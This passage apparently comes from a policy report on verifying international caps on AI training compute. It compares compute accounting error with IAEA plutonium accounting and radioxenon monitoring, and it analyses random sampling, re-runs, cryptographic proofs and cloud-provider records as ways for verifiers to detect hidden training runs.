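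The proposal was also designed to check a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D, rather than a threshold on the compute used to train a model. Under a cap of 15%, a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents could use 255,000 of them for capabilities R&D, enough for about eight runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. One such run would break a compute threshold without making the published percentages wrong. To check a threshold, the auditor would need the underlying job records and would have to add up the compute used by all the jobs that contributed to each model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also predicts that checking only aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

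### Making the error smaller

To find a run of 10²⁶ FLOP hidden in 90 days of work by 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the verifier needs a measurement error below about 1.9% of the total. If the fleet quadruples every year and the error grows in proportion, this limit falls to 0.5% after one year and 0.1% after two. No single improvement in measurement is likely to keep up with that growth for long, so it matters whether an improvement only lowers the error or also changes how the error grows with the fleet.

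With a meter on each server, the verifier doesn't have to estimate the cooling system's power and can see which machines were busy when the records list no job for them. The verifier can then compare a possible run with the error at one site or in one row of servers, rather than across the whole company. Metering this finely is expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that, for the smallest errors, every AI chip in a data center might need its own sensor, which means millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

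Shorter accounting periods give the verifier only limited help. A run lasts for months, so only part of it has to escape notice in each period, even though 6% of the fleet's computing over two weeks is only about half a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the errors in successive periods are independent, they partly cancel while the hidden run's computing keeps adding up. Over 90 days of two-week reports, an error of 6% in each would shrink to about 2.4% overall, which is still more than the 1.9% the verifier needs. If the same wrong assumption causes the error every time, it stays at 6% however often the company reports.

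Independent checks are more useful against a shared mistake. A wrong estimate of utilisation distorts the chip-hour accounts but does not change the data passing between chips, so devices that record a sample of this traffic could reveal a job that the accounts missed. Interviews and whistleblower programmes have a different advantage, because their success depends on how many people know about a run and how loyal they are, not on how many chips the company owns.

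A verifier can also reduce the amount of computing that needs explaining. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for the text of users' questions and answers but not for the data that chips exchange during a large training run. As long as the limit held, the verifier would not need to know exactly what such a group was doing. If OpenAI had placed this limit on the half of its fleet that served users in 2025, a 6% error on the rest would have amounted to 51,000 chips instead of 102,000. That is still more than the run needs, and the unrestricted half would go on growing.

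Some discrepancies will remain, and the parties need to agree in advance how to handle them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that detection will not deter a company or government that can always blame a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation. Nuclear inspectors face much the same dilemma whenever a large plant cannot account for all of its plutonium. The paper recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, then investigating each anomaly in increasing detail until the cause is clear. Baker and colleagues describe a similar sequence, which starts with a request for clarification, moves to a closer inspection of the suspect site and, in an emergency, ends with a temporary shutdown of its chips.

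## Plutonium accounting and radioxenon: treaty monitoring against a growing civilian background

For decades, the amount of missing plutonium that inspectors need to detect has stayed the same while lawful production has grown. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel from power reactors and separate out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into bombs. The largest plants can now separate tonnes of it a year, while a bomb still takes a few kilograms. Test-ban monitors have a related problem with radioactive xenon, a gas that escapes from underground nuclear explosions and also from factories that make medical isotopes. In both cases, growth in lawful activity made violations harder to detect, and the monitors responded mainly by learning more about that activity.

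### Eight kilograms out of eight tonnes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one nuclear explosive, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Inspectors should detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month if it disappears all at once, or within a year if it disappears gradually.

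Some experts consider 8 kilograms too high. The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, used 6 kilograms (von Hippel and Takubo, *Banning Plutonium Separation*, 2022). James Lovett, a former IAEA official, wrote in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990) that a more sophisticated design might need only 2 or 3.

To find out whether plutonium is missing, the plant's operator draws up a material balance, usually once a year, and the inspectors check at least some of the figures independently:

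material unaccounted for = opening stock + plutonium received − plutonium removed − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the result would be zero, but in a real plant it almost never is. Powder sticks in cracks and corners of the equipment, some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. A positive result can therefore mean theft, measurement error or plutonium left in the equipment.

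The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of which, or 8,000 kilograms, is plutonium. Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, calculated that a 1% error in the yearly plutonium balance amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. She had led the IAEA's project to design the inspections at Rokkasho.

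A loss has to be considerably larger than the typical error before an inspector can be confident that it is real. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how much larger in 1990, and Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula behind his estimate:

detection limit = 3.29 × relative error × plutonium handled between two inventories

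The 3.29 comes from the two kinds of error. To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspector has to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. To catch 95% of real losses, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645. For a plant like Rokkasho, with an error of 1% and one inventory a year, Miller arrived at 246 kilograms, or more than 30 bombs' worth. (His figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. With the full 8 tonnes, the limit is 263 kilograms.)

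The table applies the formula to three reprocessing plants at full capacity, with the same 1% error, to show what happened as plants grew.

| Plant | Plutonium per year | Error of 1% | Detection limit, one inventory a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany (from 1971) | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Tokai, Japan (from the late 1970s) | about 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg |
| Rokkasho, Japan (unfinished) | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |

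The yearly balance came close to the IAEA's goal at Karlsruhe, but it would be useless for that purpose at Rokkasho. If someone took 8 kilograms there over a year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. To reach the goal with one balance a year, the operator would have to reduce the error to 0.03%. The error in kilograms grew because the plants grew much faster than the instruments improved. The compute accounts have the same kind of proportional error, measured in FLOP.

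The Japanese citizens' group CNIC expected the problem. It noted in *Data* that Tokai had separated only 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, while Rokkasho's operators planned to separate about 3.5 tonnes in trial runs alone. It also said that even a yearly discrepancy of less than 8 kilograms could add up to more than a bomb's worth over several years.

The IAEA conceded that it could not meet its goal with material balances and adopted a second, looser goal based on what the instruments of the time could detect. For a plant of Rokkasho's size, it came to 250 kilograms. According to Lovett, measurements had improved by the mid-1980s, but the IAEA declined to tighten this figure because it did not want to penalise operators for measuring well. The IAEA's 1991 criteria no longer included the looser goal. Lyman suspects that dropping it also helped to conceal how poorly the accounts could detect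 missing plutonium.

### More frequent balances

An inspector can lower the detection limit without better instruments by drawing up the balance more often. If Rokkasho ran for 50 weeks a year, it would handle 160 kilograms of plutonium a week, and the formula would give a weekly limit of about 5 kilograms. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But cleaning out a large plant, measuring everything and reconciling the figures takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave no time for production.

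Near-real-time accountancy takes inventory without moving the plutonium. Most of it sits in storage tanks between the stages of the process, where instruments can measure the volume and concentration of the liquid. The operator estimates the rest from the concentration of what flows into each stage. These estimates add further error, so the real detection limits are higher than 5 kilograms. Lovett cites calculations by Gupta and Bicking that assume a measurement error of 1% and put the limits at 18 kilograms for a loss within one week and 24 kilograms for a loss over a year.

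A thief could take 160 grams of plutonium a week, far too little to stand out in any weekly balance. But steady theft would make the running total of unexplained plutonium climb, and a statistical procedure called Page's test checks whether the slope of that total has changed. Lovett thought operators could use such methods to reach the 8-kilogram goal with errors of 0.3%, which he considered attainable.

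His view in 1990 was that inspections at reprocessing plants were not effective but could become so, and that the remaining obstacles were more political than technical. Measurements since then have mostly disappointed. The IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001. Johnson said in 2006 that Rokkasho would fall far short of the goal even with an error of 0.7% to 0.8%. One system there for measuring plutonium inside the process had an error of 6%, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

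### Cameras, tank monitors and design checks

The IAEA supplemented the balance with other measures. From 1988 to 1992, a forum known as LASCAR brought together more than 50 experts from five countries to work out how to inspect plants of this size, and Japan paid for much of it. Kurihara's *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* summarises the main conclusion, that inspectors had a wide range of techniques for doing so effectively.

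Ehinger and Johnson (2009) wrote in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that everyone involved had always known the accounting measurements were too insensitive to detect a significant quantity statistically at a commercial plant. The inspectors therefore added other evidence, which they called assurance of "Operations as Declared". Anyone removing plutonium has to move it from a tank through a pipe, a sampling line or a waste container to somewhere outside. A camera, a radiation detector or a pressure gauge on that route may reveal the removal, even if the missing amount is far too small to show up in the yearly balance.

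Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Twelve cameras cover the spent-fuel ponds from above and six cover the unloading bays under water. Other instruments track the fuel into the cutting machine and check the chopped metal casings for undissolved plutonium. The inspectors measure the material in the process about every ten days and take samples to an on-site laboratory they share with Japan's own inspectors. Gauges in the main process tanks record how the liquid moves, so inspectors can compare an unexplained drop in one tank with what arrived in the next.

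All of this depends on knowing how the plant is built. The operator had to calibrate hundreds of tanks, and the IAEA decided that a little under 100 of them mattered for inspections. Inspectors witnessed three complete calibrations of the most important tanks. They also traced critical pipes before the builders sealed the radioactive areas, and laser-scanned rooms so that they could later check for changes. In one case, the checks revealed that air was collecting under metal sleeves in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved plutonium, causing the pressure gauges to give wrong readings. No later statistics could have corrected this error, and the operator had to cut the sleeves away at great cost.

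The system has several weaknesses. The automatic equipment cannot sample many tanks at once, so the plutonium moves while the inspectors are still counting it. Reviewing the camera footage takes a long time. Several instruments belong partly to the operator, and most were installed with little protection against tampering, so securing them later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that well-trained inspectors walking around the plant remained more valuable than any of the equipment.

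### How far critics accept these measures

Critics of reprocessing mostly agree that the additional measures help, but they don't accept that these make up for poor accounting. Kuperman and colleagues say cameras and seals usefully complement accounting but can't replace it, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch them all. They also object that the IAEA had to give up an independent laboratory at Rokkasho.

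In 2005 the operators of the Thorp reprocessing plant in England discovered that a broken pipe had leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed area over about eight months. The liquid contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. Four years earlier, the company and its European inspectors had declared near-real-time accountancy fully operational at the plant. The first sign of the leak was a discrepancy in the accounts between the plutonium that reactors had reported sending and the amount measured at the plant. But nobody was trying to hide this loss, so the episode gives little reassurance that accounting would reveal a deliberately concealed one.

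At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for grew for six years, to about 69 kilograms in 1994. Much of it was powder stuck inside the sealed boxes in which technicians handle plutonium. The instrument for measuring it in place was so imprecise that the IAEA could not rule out the loss of at least one significant quantity. The operator at first refused to cut the boxes open. After an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public, the operator closed the plant, cleaned or replaced the boxes for $100 million and, two years later, reported that less than 10 kilograms remained unexplained. It took eight years to establish that the material had probably never left the building.

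More recent critics conclude that no inspection system of this kind is good enough. Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, still puts the accuracy of IAEA measurements at often no better than about 1%, and would not allow reprocessing in countries without nuclear weapons. Von Hippel and Takubo want to ban plutonium separation for any purpose. Both proposals would remove the lawful activity that could conceal a theft. They are also motivated by dangers that better accounting would not address, such as a government openly seizing the plutonium.

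No one has yet tested the inspection system at the Rokkasho plant at the throughput the IAEA designed it for. The agency began planning for the plant in 1987. As of September 2026, the plant was still unfinished after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

### Xenon from hospitals' suppliers

Test-ban monitors cannot tell from seismic waves alone whether an explosion was nuclear, so they also look for radioactive xenon. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces this gas, and because it hardly reacts with anything, it is the product most likely to seep out of an underground test. Winds then carry it to monitoring stations, 40 of which are meant to be able to detect it.

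The most widely used radioactive tracer in medical imaging comes from molybdenum-99, which most producers make by splitting uranium. This process releases radioxenon, and the producers' factories are the main source of it in the atmosphere, ahead of nuclear power plants. Unlike seismic noise, this background rises with the demand for scans unless producers limit their emissions. In *CTBTO Announces Pledges to Limit Xenon*, Collina reported the treaty organization's warning that growing production had raised emissions and could mask the xenon from a nuclear test.

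Very small releases of radioxenon can interfere with monitoring. Experts at a workshop agreed that the CTBTO's network works well with emissions of up to 5 gigabecquerels a day, an amount of gas that undergoes five billion radioactive decays each second. If all of it were xenon-133, one of the main isotopes the stations measure, it would weigh less than a millionth of a gram. Xenon-133 has a half-life of a little over five days, so a factory with steady emissions never has more than about eight days' output in the air. The background therefore does not accumulate from year to year, but it doubles if production doubles and the filters stay the same.

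A station downwind of a factory records frequent xenon peaks unrelated to weapons. When 22 of the 40 xenon stations were certified, the CTBTO counted about 18,000 samples a year. It acknowledged that industrial releases look like those from an explosion and can reduce the network's ability to detect one. Analysts have to explain each peak or raise the alarm threshold and miss small leaks from real tests.

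Producers can help by releasing less xenon. Researchers chose the limit of 5 gigabecquerels for each factory because emissions at that level would do little harm to the network and a working factory could achieve it. Rapid decay makes the limit easier to meet, since gas held for 52 days keeps only a thousandth of its xenon-133. The limit is voluntary. Four producers first pledged to cut their emissions and share data about them, and Imaging Technology News later counted six signatories. One of them, the American company NorthStar, makes molybdenum-99 without splitting uranium and so releases no xenon.

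The other remedy is to account for the xenon instead of reducing it. An instrument in the factory's chimney, or stack, measures how much xenon leaves, for example every hour. Meteorologists use these figures and a computer model of the winds to calculate how much of the gas should have reached each station and when. If a station measures ten units of xenon and the calculation shows that nine came from a known factory, analysts only have to explain the remaining unit. Errors in the stack data or the weather model carry over into the result, and a 10% error in the nine units would be almost as large as the remainder. Randy Bell, who directed the CTBTO's data centre, said in the CTBTO's *Zero Tolerance for Xenon* that knowing about emissions helps but reducing them is better.

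Neither remedy had solved the problem by the early 2020s, when the xenon background at some stations was still high enough to make nuclear tests hard to detect. But unlike the plutonium inspectors, the network can do part of its work without the affected measurements, because it can still detect and locate an explosion by its seismic waves.

### Fixed thresholds and a faster background

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP resembles the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium in that neither rises when lawful activity does. The yearly plutonium throughput of the Rokkasho plant is about 27 times that of the Karlsruhe plant, so 8 kilograms is 0.1% of throughput at Rokkasho, compared with 2.7% at Karlsruhe. Measurement error stayed near 1%, so the accounts went from being nearly precise enough to detect a loss of 8 kilograms to being far too imprecise. The argument's fourth premise describes this history well if the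 inspector has only the yearly balance.

The premise is much weaker when more evidence is available. A camera on a plant's only door stays just as accurate when more plutonium passes through the plant, and a stack monitor lets analysts subtract a factory's xenon whatever its output. Traffic recorders and checked job records could serve the same purpose for AI. Experience at Tokai and Rokkasho, where later additions were difficult and expensive, suggests building them in before a site opens.

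A verifier monitoring AI companies would have far less time to do this. The world's stock of separated civilian plutonium grew from about 100 tonnes in 1990 to just over 300 in 2020, or roughly 4% a year. If AI capacity triples annually, it grows 27-fold in three years. The IAEA spent more than six years on the TRP Improvement Plan, a programme to strengthen inspections at a single plant in Tokai that was already running.

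The nuclear monitors also knew which sites to watch. Five commercial reprocessing plants were operating in 2012, and a handful of companies made most medical isotopes. A verifier of compute would have many more sites to watch and could not install monitoring equipment at undeclared data centers.

Cooperation is probably the largest difference. The team that designed the inspections at Rokkasho named full cooperation between the IAEA, the government and the operator as the most important factor in their success. Isotope producers had even less reason to resist, because xenon is a waste product and they could release less of it without selling fewer isotopes. An AI company cannot reduce its lawful computing without giving up business, though it can make that computing easier to explain. If the company itself wants to hide a run, its records are as unreliable as stack data from a factory trying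 to conceal a bomb test.

For years the IAEA kept 8 kilograms of plutonium as its official detection goal while judging large plants by a standard of about 250 kilograms. An AI treaty could drift into the same position, with an official threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and auditors who can only find runs ten times as large. Governments that rely on such a treaty would need to know both the official threshold and the size of run that auditors can actually detect.

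## Random sampling and the cost of checking a larger fleet

Auditors could avoid that position by checking random samples of a fleet's work instead of trying to account for all of it. If a verifier can recognise forbidden training from one chip, checking any one of the 32,000 H100s in a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to detect it, however badly the verifier misjudges what millions of other chips were doing. Sampling is therefore the best reply to premise 4, that the amount of computing a verifier can miss grows with capacity. But the number of samples has to grow with the fleet, and each one has to be reasonably conclusive.

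### Snapshots, inspections and partial re-runs

The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model. During training, each chip's memory holds some of the model's parameters, numbers that change with every update. Shavit proposed that the chip's built-in software should copy them at random moments, about once every ten days on average. The operator keeps the copy, or snapshot, and the chip stores only a hash of it, a short code that practically no other copy would produce. An inspector can later use the hash to confirm that the operator has handed over the right snapshot.

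Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They visit the data center or have the chips brought to a neutral site, check the serial numbers, read out the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Remote reports would be cheaper, but a government could probably defeat the protections on a chip in its possession. Most ways of doing this leave physical damage that an inspector can see.

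The verifier can't interpret a snapshot alone, so the operator must also supply a record of the training that produced it. The record contains the code and settings, the data in order, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the whole model. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, restarts training from the earlier one in each pair, and checks whether the result comes close to the later one. If the record is genuine, the verifier can use it to work out how much computing the run has used.

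### Three samples per run

Suppose that a hidden run takes a share s of a fleet's chip-time over a year, and that the verifier examines m randomly chosen moments of chip-time. The verifier has to draw them from chip-time rather than from the operator's list of jobs, because a hidden run isn't on the list. Each sample misses the run with probability 1 − s. If the samples are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

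(1 − s)^m

For a small s, this is close to e^(−s × m). The verifier has a 95% chance of catching the run when this equals 0.05, which happens when s × m is about 3. The number of samples is therefore

m ≈ 3 / s

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 1/2,000 of the computation that 16 million H100-equivalents can do in a year, so the verifier needs about 6,000 samples. Once the fleet triples, the run's share falls to 1/6,000 and the verifier needs about 18,000 samples.

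The verifier needs one sample for every 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the fleet performs, or about 23 million H100-hours. At that rate, a run of threshold size receives three samples on average, regardless of where it takes place or how long it lasts. Splitting the run among several companies does not help the operators hide it as long as the verifier samples every company. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would receive about 640 samples a year. In the same fleet, compute accounting with an error of 6% could overlook thirteen threshold-size runs a year.

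Shavit's own relation also allows for several rounds of inspection and for chips that have not yet stored a snapshot. In slightly different notation, it is

n = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − h × q)] × (M / D)

where n is the number of chips to inspect in each round, p the desired chance of detection, M the number of days between rounds and D the length of the run in days. The run uses a share h of the fleet's chips. For a threshold of H FLOP and C chips that each perform v FLOP a day, h is H / (v × D × C). The last quantity, q, is the chance that a chip from the run has stored at least one snapshot, which is 1 − e^(−f × M) if chips store f snapshots a day on average.

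For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a fleet of 10 million H100s, Shavit calculated 6,020 inspections a year. In a fleet of 100,000 the number is 60, the same 0.06% of the chips. (The first figure is close to the 6,000 above by coincidence. Shavit assumed a larger run, a smaller fleet and a detection target of 90%, which all lower the number, but also a run that uses every chip at full speed, which raises it.)

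An operator gains little by changing how many chips the run uses and for how long. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the verifier gets more rounds in which to find them. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

### A fixed rate and a fixed budget

Whether fleet growth helps the operator depends on whether the number of samples grows too. The table assumes that the fleet starts at 16 million H100-equivalents and triples every year, and that every sample taken from the run is conclusive.

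| Years of growth | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Samples needed for 95% detection | Detection with 6,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 | 63% |
| 2 | 1 in 18,000 | 54,000 | 28% |
| 3 | 1 in 54,000 | 160,000 | 10% |

Premise 4 is false if the verifier keeps its sampling rate fixed, because the chance of detection stays at 95%. If its inspection budget is fixed instead, the premise is true, and after three years the verifier would miss nine runs out of ten.

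The verifier has to set the sampling rate per FLOP rather than per chip. If chips become three times as fast, the operator needs only a third as many for the same run, so an inspector who samples the same fraction of chips as before is a third as likely to find one of them. The verifier should therefore sample a GB200-type chip 2.5 times as often as an H100.

A high threshold would require a manageable number of inspectors. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators brought them to a central site. At that pace, 6,000 samples a year would require six inspectors and 160,000 would require 160, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Lower thresholds require far more samples. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require 600,000 a year for the 2025 fleet. If the threshold started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell sixfold a year,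 the number of samples needed each year would rise from 6,000 to almost 2 million in two years.

If people do the checking, even a fixed sampling rate gradually becomes more expensive relative to the industry's spending on chips. Each dollar spent on chips buys about 50% more capacity every year, so the number of samples to check per dollar also rises by about 50%. Checks that run on computers get cheaper along with the chips.

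### Samples that reveal a run only sometimes

Now suppose that a sample that lands on the hidden run reveals it with probability q. The chance that any one sample succeeds is then q × s, and the verifier needs

m ≈ 3 / (q × s)

A test that works half the time raises the number from 6,000 to 12,000, and a test that works one time in a hundred raises it to 600,000.

In Shavit's scheme, q depends partly on how often the chips store snapshots. If each chip stores one every ten days on average, 95% of the run's chips have at least one after 30 days, and the verifier needs only about 5% more samples than if all of them did. If each stores one every 300 days on average, just under 10% have one after 30 days, and the verifier needs about ten times as many samples. But every snapshot briefly stops the chip, and perhaps all the others working in step with it.

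A snapshot from early in the run also doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before the threshold. Shavit therefore claims to detect only runs at least twice the size entered in the formula, since a snapshot from the second half of such a run shows that it passed the threshold. To cover every run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier has to enter 5 × 10²⁵, which doubles the number of inspections.

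An operator could make q extremely small, for example by joining pieces of different training runs and presenting them as one. Each piece would pass a re-run, and only the joins would be false. If a record had 10,000 segments and one false join, a verifier who re-ran one random segment would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend instead running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for abrupt jumps in the parameters.

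An operator could also declare one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that the verifier can reproduce.

Checking more samples does not help against a disguise that always works, because q is then zero. A program might appear to train while only copying the expected parameters out of its "data". Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of training, and that the model shows memorisation of its most recent training data. But these defences are rules of thumb, and by 2023 researchers had already defeated an early version of the re-running test. The verifier has one advantage, because the operator must commit to a record without knowing which tests will follow. Shavit compares this to the IAEA's practice of keeping some of its detection methods secret.

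A simpler gap is that some chips would have to be exempt from the scheme. Data centers also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to detect when it was training a model and should store snapshots. If 1% of the 16 million chips were exempt, those 160,000 chips could carry out five 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at the same time.

### Re-running work in 2026

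A re-run is useful only if honest work gives the same result twice. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits, which may eventually change a word in a model's answer. In tests for *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated inferences with the same model and input produced different text. At that rate, a verifier who treated every difference as a violation would get about 1,200 false alarms from 6,000 honest samples.

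Operators can reduce these differences by recording more about the original work. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists details such as the exact software versions, the number and arrangement of the chips, and the other requests the server was handling in the same batch. Even a complete record does not guarantee an identical repeat if some operation is inherently variable.

Software can remove much of this variation. For production training, the AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines use deterministic software, which performs operations in the same order every time. DeepSeek describes the loss of speed as minimal, and Thinking Machines puts it at 5%.

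This loss could take up much more computing capacity than the re-runs. If re-running each of 6,000 samples required 10,000 chips for an hour, the total would be 60 million chip-hours, or 0.04% of what 16 million chips supply in a year. A 5% loss of speed across the whole fleet would be equivalent to leaving 800,000 chips idle all year.

The re-run also needs a machine that both sides accept. The operator may fear that a server supplied by the verifier would expose its models, methods and customers' data, while the verifier may suspect that a server supplied by the operator would fake the re-run. Shavit proposed a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, which would report only whether the work passed. Engineers might limit a server's hidden leaks to 1,000 bits a second, so that leaking a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years. But a valuable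 training method may fit on a few pages, which would leak in minutes at that rate.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way to record the evidence for random checks. Network taps, devices that read the traffic on a cable, would calculate hashes of everything entering and leaving a data center. Only the hashes would go to the verifier, who could later ask the operator to bring a random sample of the original data to a secure facility, where the computations would be re-run.

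These taps sit between the cluster and the outside world, so they mainly record users' questions and the model's answers. A hidden run might send almost nothing out until it finished. Further taps between the servers could capture the data that chips exchange during training, but at 100 gigabytes a second, each one would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so these taps would also have to record only a sample. Baker and colleagues say that no one has yet solved the problem of using such data to establish that a cluster ran only the declared program.

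For fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system close to Shavit's idea. It divides the model into blocks of layers and records the numbers that pass between them. A customer can then choose any block and training step, and a protected area of a chip reruns only that part of the training.

Cryptography may eventually make a shared server unnecessary. An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation was correct without revealing the model. Such proofs are slow to produce, but random sampling makes them practical by limiting how many are needed. In September 2026, *Seal, Then Sample* reported about 13.9 hours of computing to prove one inference by a model with 70 billion parameters, and 46 seconds to check the proof. Two months later, *Sable* (2026) reported 106 seconds to prove an inference of 4,096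 tokens by a 64-layer model. At that speed, one machine could produce 6,000 such proofs in about a week.

Both results concern inference, and proving a large training run is harder. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that it can be done but acknowledge that enforcing compute thresholds still depends on developers' self-reports.

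### Telling training from other work

An exact re-run confirms that a program produced a certain result, but the verifier still has to decide whether the program was training a model. An operator could write the code to hide its purpose. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to identify, since much of the computing goes into letting the model attempt tasks, and each attempt is ordinary inference. A verifier could require operators to declare a fixed list of models, so that any new version would stand out.

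*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, proposes testing whether a data center's work divides into pieces that a verifier can repeat separately. A model's answer to a user can be repeated this way because it depends on a fixed model and a small amount of text. A step in a large training run, however, depends on everything the model has learned so far, which can take up many terabytes. The paper argues that a data center could not pass this test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to cheat. The operator would not have to reveal confidential code. If attempts to break the argument fail, the verifier would no longer need to understand each program.

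No one has yet combined all these parts in a working system for large data centers. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides had verified, to be used for confidential checks.

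### New chips and old ones

Rapid growth also helps the verifier, because chips without built-in monitoring quickly become a small share of the total. If every chip sold after a given date can record its own work, and capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the older chips' share after t years is 1 / gᵗ. When capacity triples annually, they make up a third of the total after one year, 11% after two and 4% after three. Monitoring built into every chip sold from January 2024 would have covered roughly 92% of capacity within two years.

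The older chips, however, still have enough capacity for hundreds of training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as new ones got faster. That is true if a rule's threshold rises with the frontier, but if the threshold is fixed, the older chips can be used to reach it until they wear out. Because the number of older chips does not grow, about 6,000 conclusive samples a year would keep the chance of finding a run on them at 95%, however many new chips the industry added, provided that the verifier knew where the older ones were. Inspectors could concentrate their visits on the older chips while the new chips reported more of their work automatically.

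Random sampling depends on monitoring that a determined operator cannot defeat. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that several cloud providers already offer protected areas in their chips that can certify which model produced an answer, but that the main AI services have not built this into their products. It estimates that companies would need two to three years to comply with a law requiring them to do so. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is unsure whether these areas are secure enough for verification. If every new chip had the same flaw, a growing fleet would contain more flawed chips.

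Network taps don't rely on the chips, and technicians could add them to existing data centers. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found no published design for hardware that hashes a model's internal data as it travels between chips. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists as an open question whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time, and calls for trials that start with inference.

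The longer built-in monitoring is delayed, the more chips will be made without it. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and monitoring arrives in two to three years, the stock of chips without it will by then be six to sixteen times as large as today's.

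## Hiding a run from a cloud provider, a regulator or another state

Until chips can report their own work, what a verifier learns about a fleet depends on who is hiding the run and from whom. In a hyperscaler's fleet, a customer can hide a run from the provider, the provider can hide one from its government, or a government can hide one from other governments, perhaps with the provider's help. A growing fleet helps the customer least, because the provider keeps a separate record for every account.

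### A customer and its cloud provider

A cloud company has to know what each customer uses in order to reserve the machines and send the bill. According to Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, providers already record how many chips of which type a customer has booked and for how long, how much data moves between the machines and in and out of the data center, and how much electricity the work takes. Some also record how busy each chip is. Providers do not collect the customer's code or training data, since that would violate the customer's privacy.

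A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on rented H100s appears in these records as about 69 million chip-hours, whether the provider owns 100,000 chips or 5 million. A larger provider has more accounts of that size to check, but not very many. With 5 million H100-equivalents, it can have at most 156 customers using 32,000 each at the same time, or about 470 once its fleet has tripled, and its staff could telephone all of them. At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the maximum would be about 15,600 customers, rising to 47,000 after the tripling, and the provider would need an automatic way to choose which ones to question.

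*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a warning scheme proposed by Egan and Heim. The cloud provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of the regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the first warning came at half the threshold, a steady 90-day run that reached the threshold on its last day would trigger it on day 45.

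A customer might divide a training run among several accounts or providers, so the accounts have to be linked to the people behind them. Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting such a division is "probably both feasible and practical". They assume that providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, so few parties would need to share records.

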